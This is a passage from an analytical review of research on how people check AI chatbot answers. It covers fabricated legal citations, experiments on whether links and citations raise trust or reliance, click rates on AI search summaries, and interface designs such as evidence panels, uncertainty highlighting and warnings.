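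Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of the American cases involve someone other than a lawyer, presumably often people representing themselves. They may not have access to a commercial legal database, which would make it harder for them to interpret a search that finds nothing.

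The rise is partly due to increased detection, since opponents and judges now know to look for fakes. Charlotin also notes that the database doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It also misses lawyers who look up an invented case, find nothing and leave it out, because no court decision results. That is a more basic gap for studying what people do after a failed check. The totals also combine people who never looked with any who looked, found nothing and filed anyway, as happened in Mata, so they can't show how common the second group is.

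Courts tend not to accept the software's error as an excuse. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several jurisdictions have treated fake citations as failures of professional verification. Customers who don't check an AI's answer get more sympathy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on the same website.

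### The missing experiment

Neither Yazan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues controlled what people found when they checked, so it is hard to tell how the result affected what people did next. People who find nothing may be worse at searching or may have received a more unusual claim, and either could also affect whether they believe the AI. To isolate the effect of a failed check, researchers would have to assign the result at random and then see whether people still side with the AI.

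None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate did this, going by the descriptions in their review. The six that examined verification measured things like how often people detected errors, whether they copied or corrected the AI's text, and whether they chose its answer over looking the question up.

The experiment would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could show every participant the same reference from a chatbot and ask them to search for it in a catalogue that the researchers control. The catalogue would randomly show each participant a matching record, a conflicting record or no record. Participants would say how likely the reference was to be real before and after the search, and then decide whether to cite it.

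The researchers could also tell some people that the catalogue holds half of all such works and others that it holds 99%. Someone who starts 90% sure should still be about 82% sure after an empty search of the smaller catalogue, but only about 8% sure after an empty search of the larger one. People who stay near 90% in both cases are trusting the AI's word over the search. Those who drop to the same middling figure in both are taking the failed search into account but not how complete the catalogue is.

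Another group could receive the same reference from a human colleague, which would show whether people give an AI more benefit of the doubt than they give each other. Participants' decisions about whether to cite the reference would show who uses it despite no longer believing in it.

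## Do citations lead people to check, or only to trust?

Many chatbots now put links to web pages beside their answers. A link makes an answer easier to check, because users can click instead of searching for evidence themselves. Blanchard and colleagues think this is why sources seem to help people more than explanations do. A link also signals that somebody could check the answer, which may reassure people who never click.

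A human author's citations give even readers who don't check them some reason to trust the text. If a footnote in a newspaper is wrong, another reader may follow it and complain. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and if that user doesn't check it, usually nobody will.

A link is evidence for an answer only if right answers have links more often than wrong ones, and chatbots attach links to nearly everything. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told six models to cite their sources, and they gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers. Having links was not associated with accuracy. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and adds links to 97% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Seeing a link should then raise a user's confidence in an answer from 90% to 90.2%.

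### Do irrelevant links raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type in ten questions of their choice and showed them ChatGPT's answers. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer and a third saw five. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when hovered over. For some people, the addresses came from a Google search for the answer. For others, they were picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

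On a scale from 1 to 10, people's trust in the answers averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, but *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites other research in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported the claims.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, after adjustment for factors such as age and politics. The paper's abstract says that trust increased even when the citations were random, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers the random citations that people hovered over, and it showed no significant difference.

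The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, although some people rate everything highly. If 30% of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, the true margins of error would be almost twice those reported. The overall effect of citations would still be distinguishable from zero, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and they tended to trust those 193 less. Hovering may have exposed bad citations, but Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that people hovered because they already had doubts. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that part of trusting someone is not monitoring them.

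One result fits the second explanation better. People who hovered over a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. But there were few such cases, and someone can reject one answer without blaming the chatbot. Also, a web address may show that a page is about the wrong subject, but not whether the page supports the answer. Separating the two explanations would have required a trust rating from before each check as well as after it.

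### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They recruited 4,927 people to represent American adults, though only 9% were over 65, compared with 22% of the population. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The topics included gun control, immigration and how often adults need vaccines.

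Some people saw only the text, while others saw it with links or with highlighting that marked uncertain statements. Another group saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Everyone rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and the average of these ratings was the trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

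| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small on a seven-point scale. Links raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations, while relevant citations raised it by about 0.17 in Ding's experiment. The finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search rests mainly on their willingness to share. The difference in trust itself was no longer significant when Li and Aral used a test that randomly reshuffles people's group assignments.

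The paper also concludes that links raise trust even when they are wrong or invented, but the experiment tested this only by replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one and leaving the rest alone. The researchers could do this for only seven of the nine topics, because Google's answers on the other two were already faulty. One of those answers, on fighting inflation, included measures against deflation.

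A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to suggest that one bad link removes at most about half of the trust that links add. Nobody in the experiment saw an answer whose links were all bad, and the closest evidence on that case is Ding's estimate of 0.13, which is uncertain.

According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green highlighting, which marked better-supported statements. Orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, so people had good reason to trust those answers less. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors.

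Most of these results are ratings, and nobody had to act on an answer. People with links did spend about six seconds longer on each page, where a typical visit lasted about 50 seconds, and they clicked slightly more. But the click count covered the whole page, including the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many links people opened. People whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust it noticeably less, although they spent the most time on that answer.

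### Links and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether 308 Americans accepted an AI's answers to eight questions. Each question, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, had two possible answers. The AI, an imaginary one called Theta, was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

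The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, calculated from these rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

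The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Adding links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while adding explanations made them accept more of both.

An explanation could also help people notice an error. Theta told some people that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then said that Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

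Even with links, people accepted about 70% of Theta's wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and about 20% when there were no links.

People who opened a link still sided with a wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may not have found the relevant passage. The error may also have been hard to spot on the linked pages, because Kim and colleagues collected the links for wrong answers by asking another AI, Perplexity, why the wrong answer was correct. Others may have read the correct figure and stayed with Theta anyway, but click records can't show how many.

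Forty-five participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the links contradicted it. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. They checked its sources 30 times and still ended up with its wrong answer in four of those cases.

### Why links can raise trust and reduce reliance

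The first two experiments suggest that links make people more trusting, while Kim's suggests that links make them harder to fool. This difference comes largely from what the researchers measured. Kim's participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answers. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but people accepted the answer 10 percentage points less often. The researchers might have concluded that links make people more gullible if they had collected only the ratings.

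*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched an AI's claims to the evidence for them. The display lowered trust but did not detectably change how much people relied on the AI.

Links probably affect people differently depending on whether they click. An answer with links may seem better supported to people who don't open them, but opening one sometimes shows people that the answer is wrong. When Theta's answer was wrong, links raised people's accuracy by about 8 points. If people who clicked would otherwise have been as accurate as those who didn't, a little over half of that gain came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked. The rest could be chance, or seeing the web addresses may have helped people who never opened them.

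The tasks differed too. Kim's questions had definite answers, half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants could often check them by opening the links. One of Li and Aral's questions was whether gun control reduces crime, which a reader can rarely settle by opening a link. Ding's participants chose their own questions, and nobody recorded whether ChatGPT's answers were correct. Kim's experiment shows the effect of good links, but it included no bad ones, so it can't show whether people would notice them.

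All three experiments paid a flat fee, from $2 to $3.75, whether or not participants were right, so payment doesn't explain the different results. People with something at stake might open more links, just as pay and feedback made people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

Kim's ratings also help show whether checking exposes faults or people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, which Ding's experiment left open. People who opened a link rated right answers 0.25 points lower for justification than people who didn't, and wrong answers 0.79 points lower. The gap for right answers fits the idea that doubters are more likely to check. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that opening the links also exposed faults, because without links people rated wrong answers about as well justified as right ones.

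A pilot study with six participants suggests the same. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some of its answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. The researchers decided which answers had the warning, so differences in how suspicious people are by nature don't fully explain the extra checks. After opening a source, people accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

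People who opened the source and rejected 84% of the answers with unrelated citations must have rejected many correct ones, because Sohn and colleagues had made half of the chatbot's answers correct whether or not the citation matched. The numbers are also puzzling because they imply that people who left the source closed accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 60% of those with matching ones, although they had seen neither page.

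### How often do people open the links?

People rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% for pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26% compared with 16%).

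These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the type of search, but this doesn't prove that the overviews caused them. The 1% is also a slight undercount, because it includes only the next page a person visited and only the first three sources in each overview. Some people may also have checked the overview against ordinary results, and many answers, such as a film's release date, are hardly worth checking. But small habits matter at the scale AI Overviews have reached. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that they spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

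People check more when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. For most of the chatbots, their average satisfaction rating was still above 4 out of 5.

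In Kim's online experiment, people opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that included links. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, participants did so for 64%. Experiments therefore probably overstate how often people check in ordinary life, and may also overstate the benefit of links.

### Does the linked page support the answer?

People who do click a citation will now usually find a real page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1–2% of citations were invented, both in records of real use and in controlled tests. *GhostCite* found much higher rates, but for academic references. The chatbots in the newer study took most of their links from search results they had just retrieved, which makes invented links less likely.

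A cited page can exist and still not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three AI models gave when answering unsolved questions in biomedicine. It found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% were the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the last figure at 11%. Answers to everyday searches are better supported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the overviews cited and found that 89% were consistent with them. Unsupported claims were more often missing from the sources than contradicted by them. Some of the missing support may have been on social media pages that the researchers didn't collect, but at least 5% of the claims would still have lacked support.

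The results of a different analysis sound much worse. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct overviews, the share that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

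The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because one counts claims and the other counts whole answers. Overviews in the first analysis averaged about 13 claims. If 11% of claims lacked support and the unsupported ones were spread at random, 78% of overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the worst overviews, which would lower that percentage.

A user who checks one link learns little about the rest of an answer. Checking one claim at random would reveal a problem only about 11% of the time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that answers with citations had nine on average. At a minute each, checking them all would take nine minutes, for an answer that took seconds to get.

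If linked pages never fully support a wrong answer, Oumi's figures imply that a user who finds incomplete support for an overview should lower their confidence in it from 85% to 68% with Gemini 2, but only from 91% to 85% with Gemini 3. Incomplete support is now weaker evidence of a mistake because the answers became more accurate while the links became less complete. A user who disregards a poor citation may therefore be judging the answer sensibly, but would still be unwise to cite that page.

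Finally, a page that does support an answer may itself be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit of 19,154 pages cited by AI search engines, in which a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if another language model trained on similar data wrote the page, using it to check the answer may be close to circular.

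## Which interface designs help people reject wrong answers and keep right ones?

With a link, users still have to open the page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the answer. Other designs reduce this work by displaying the passage, marking doubtful figures or having the AI express uncertainty. A good design makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, which would raise d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the two. Trials that measure only trust, or use only false claims, can't show whether a design does this.

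### Showing the evidence

When researchers ask an AI about a set of papers, *PaperTrail* tries to show which of the answer's claims the papers support and what the answer leaves out. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists each paper's claims, and the software finds sentences in the paper that closely resemble each claim, to use as evidence. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into separate claims. The software then selects the paper claims relevant to the question and matches them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing. A side panel shows the paper claims that the answer includes on teal cards and the ones it omits on red cards, each with its evidence.

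In the trial, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each revised two 300-word AI drafts about papers on Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler display that showed the source passage when they clicked a sentence. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. But they changed the drafts about as much either way, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a score where 1 means no words were changed.

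The researchers offer three explanations. Learning an unfamiliar display may have distracted people from editing. People may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to anything seriously wrong. Or PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, so the effects on editing cancelled out. Lack of time probably mattered too. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per draft, a new question took around 90 seconds to answer, and more than half the participants complained about the time limit. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

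With 26 people, the margin of error on the difference in editing is probably 0.10 to 0.15, depending on how consistently each person edited. PaperTrail is unlikely to have lowered the score by 0.20, but it could have lowered it by 0.08. The fall in trust could be anything from 0.1 to 1 point.

The score also counts words without considering their meaning. Someone who corrects one false number and changes nothing else appears to rely on the AI almost completely, while someone who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false number appears to rely on it very little. Nobody checked whether the participants had removed errors, so the trial can't show whether PaperTrail helped them reject wrong claims or keep right ones.

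Another approach is to reduce how much people have to read. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, work with journalists who use AI to extract officers' names from long police files. Their software finds a short passage from which the same model gives the same answer, then trims it until removing any one sentence would change the answer. Asking a model which sentences its answer came from works less well. In tests with three models, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer between 53% and 74% of the time.

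A passage like this is quick to check, but it only shows what the answer depends on. A model that misreads a sentence in the full file may well misread it again in the passage. Trimming the file also removes any text the model didn't need to produce its answer, which could include a later correction. In tests on seven datasets, the model always gave the same answer from the passage as from the full file, but that doesn't show whether the passages help people catch mistakes.

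*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people caught mistakes. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, others had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and others had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

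The paragraphs saved time, and people judged answers about as well with them as with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people accepted more answers and missed more errors. This is unsurprising because the explanations came from the same model that had produced the answers, and the researchers had told it to justify each answer, right or wrong. Checking an answer by reading its explanation was therefore nearly circular, although the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite its instructions. Irons and colleagues think the full article may be safer than the paragraphs for complicated answers.

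Explanations did less harm in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where they didn't make people accept more of the AI's mistakes. People could also open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% of participants always opened both. Some said they used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. In the experiment with the imaginary AI Theta, by contrast, people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. Explanations may be fairly harmless to people who also read the evidence, but those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

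### Adding a web search

If the AI's source is wrong, a passage from that source won't reveal the problem, but a separate search might. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 Americans rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three were right, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results beside each one. A third group had to run a search for each question and upload a screenshot of the results.

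| | Right answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, lowering the ratings of wrong answers but not of right ones. The rating gap between right answers and answers with minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when results were on the screen, and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

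Only people who ran their own searches rated right answers higher than people without search results did. The search results were about equally relevant and accurate in both search groups, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence an AI supplies to support its own answers. However, the difference between the two search groups' ratings of right answers was only just statistically significant.

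The improvement was also limited. Even after searching, people gave minor hallucinations an average rating of about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so the experiment shows how people respond when a search finds the truth but provides little evidence about what they do when it finds nothing.

Both search groups rated the AI a little lower than the group that saw only its answers. A company that adds search results to help users catch errors may therefore make its product less popular.

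People who aren't made to search often settle for one answer. In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to work out which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5. On the easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long.

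In the last comparison, the AI tended to report a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the figure with the seats folded down. 93% of people using the search engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those using the AI.

All 27 people who received a wrong answer from the AI chose the wrong car, and none of them asked again about either car. The other 24, who make up the 47%, chose correctly because the AI had given them correct information, often after they had put the question in their own words or split it into smaller ones. At the end, the AI group rated their results as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

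### Marking the doubtful parts

In another experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colour could prompt people to ask again. They gave 120 people an AI tool for comparing cars, based on GPT-3, an older model. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and for two of the three groups, the tool coloured a measurement red if that probability was 50% or less. One of these groups also saw the other measurements in green.

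When the AI was likely to be wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups, so people kept the right answers while rejecting more of the wrong ones. Most of the gain came from people who saw red and asked a further question.

But the researchers had made sure that asking again would help by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult comparison. Outside the experiment, asking the same AI again is a circular check, and the user might get the same wrong number, no longer marked in red.

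The researchers had also chosen a task in which the AI's mistakes tended to come with low probabilities. But a model can give a wrong answer a high probability, and a low probability may reflect only uncertainty about phrasing. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and others in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit was more useful than highlighting the code to which the model gave a low probability.

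The more often an AI marks right figures in red, the less a red mark should worry users. Suppose that 10% of an AI's figures are wrong, and that it marks 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Then 44% of the red figures are wrong, along with 4% of the unmarked ones. Users should look up a red figure rather than simply reject it, because more than half of the red figures are right.

Results are less encouraging when the signal suits the task less well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. The researchers compared highlighting uncertain words, showing a permanent disclaimer, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. Some participants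 became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

An AI can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from an AI that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but". People who saw "I'm not sure" got 73% of the questions right, while those who saw no such phrases got 64%. People who saw the impersonal wording got 68%, a gain that could be due to chance.

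The researchers added these phrases at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no doubtful phrases | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| "I'm not sure" group: plain answers | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
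| "I'm not sure" group: doubtful answers | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| "It's not clear" group: plain answers | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| "It's not clear" group: doubtful answers | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

Within each group, the phrases mostly made people more cautious. "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers and left d′ almost unchanged. "It's not clear" lowered acceptance of right answers nearly as much as it lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

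More surprisingly, people in the "I'm not sure" group also did better on answers without the phrase. Seeing it in some answers may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong in any answer. They reported searching the web somewhat more than the group that saw no expressions of doubt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, and the rates are estimates from separate statistical models, so the d′ values are approximate.

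Adding doubt at random would be a bad policy for a reliable AI. At the rates seen in the "I'm not sure" group, the phrase would raise the share of sound decisions by about 3 points if half of the answers were wrong, but lower it by about 2 points if only 10% were. If the AI attached the phrase only to its wrong answers, the share would rise slightly even when 90% of its answers were right. The benefit therefore depends on whether the AI can detect its likely errors. The experiment used answers from July 2023, and research by then had found that chatbots' expressions of doubt matched their errors poorly.

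### General warnings and specific corrections

The easiest design to implement is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested several kinds of warning on a total of 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a misleading article that the researchers had assembled from ChatGPT's output. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. All participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that lower taxes for companies and high earners would help all of society.

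The article swayed people to a similar degree whether it named ChatGPT or a human as its author. Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", had no detectable effect on how much it swayed them or how much they trusted AI. A longer warning, which people read before the article, explained that AI can repeat human biases and invent facts. It lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence in either.

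In the second experiment, some people instead read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction did significantly reduce the article's influence, by 0.36 standard deviations, but the warning's estimated effect was 0.25, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. People who received both the warning and the correction were less influenced than people who received only one, and did not differ significantly from a group that had never seen the misleading article.

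Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning on its own had little effect because readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. That fits with the experiments on altered word lists, where people who knew somebody had tampered with their file could compare it with what they remembered. A reader who knows nothing to check a professor's 30% figure against can only become vaguely suspicious of it.

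None of the participants in these experiments read an accurate AI article on the same subject, so the results don't show whether the warning would also have made people reject true claims. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which warnings did help people distinguish hallucinations from genuine answers. General warnings can therefore sometimes help, but a correction has the advantage of identifying what is wrong. However, somebody has to know the claim is false before the reader sees it, which is rarely possible with an answer a chatbot has just generated.

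### Which designs explain a failed check?

Most of these designs encourage people to doubt an answer without helping them work out whether a check failed because of the claim, the AI or the search. A number shown in red indicates which figure to look up, but not where to look or what finding nothing would mean.

The way an AI words its uncertainty affects what people think caused it. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw "I'm not sure", 21% attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". Those who saw "It's not clear" were more likely to think that the AI had found conflicting information or that the question was hard (52% compared with 41%). A few people thought the AI was trying to avoid liability or seem more human. None of these explanations was right, because the researchers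 had inserted the phrases at random. A real chatbot could tell users whether its sources disagreed or whether it had found none, so they wouldn't have to guess.

Passages and search results are most informative when they contradict the answer, because the reader can see the conflict. They are less clear when there is no evidence to find. The software that Irons and colleagues tested always displayed three paragraphs from the article. When nothing in the article supported an answer, the user had to work out that all three were irrelevant, even though they shared some words with the answer.

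PaperTrail comes closest to reporting an empty search because it can flag part of an answer as unsupported. But *PaperTrail* acknowledges that users can't easily tell whether a flag means the AI made a mistake or the papers don't cover the point. The software can also miss a claim that is in the papers. It recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in biomedical abstracts in one test, and 62% of a list that a language model had compiled in another. If it makes no other errors, a user who is 90% sure that a claim is in the papers should be about 52% sure after a failed match in the first case, but still 77% sure in the second. The display doesn't give users these figures, so they can't tell how seriously to take a flag.

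Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's lets them see a different kind of conflict, between the two answers. In the trivia searches, people who had committed to an answer first seemed less likely to mistake the internet's knowledge for their own. *PaperTrail* also cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and others in which designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. But such designs can annoy users, and they help most when the user knows something about the subject. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for an initial answer because they had chosen questions they didn't expect people to be able to answer unaided.

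A chatbot could display a "no source found" message to help people who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge. None of the trials above tested such a message, though PaperTrail's flags are similar. On its own, the message could lead people to reject real but obscure works, just as a general warning might. It would be better to also tell people where the software searched and how complete that collection is. Researchers could test the message with and without these details by attaching it to real and invented references.

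The message could also include any contrary evidence. For *Varghese*, the invented case in *Mata v. Avianca*, it could have shown that the cited page belongs to a different case. The lawyer would then have had much less reason to blame his search for not finding the case.
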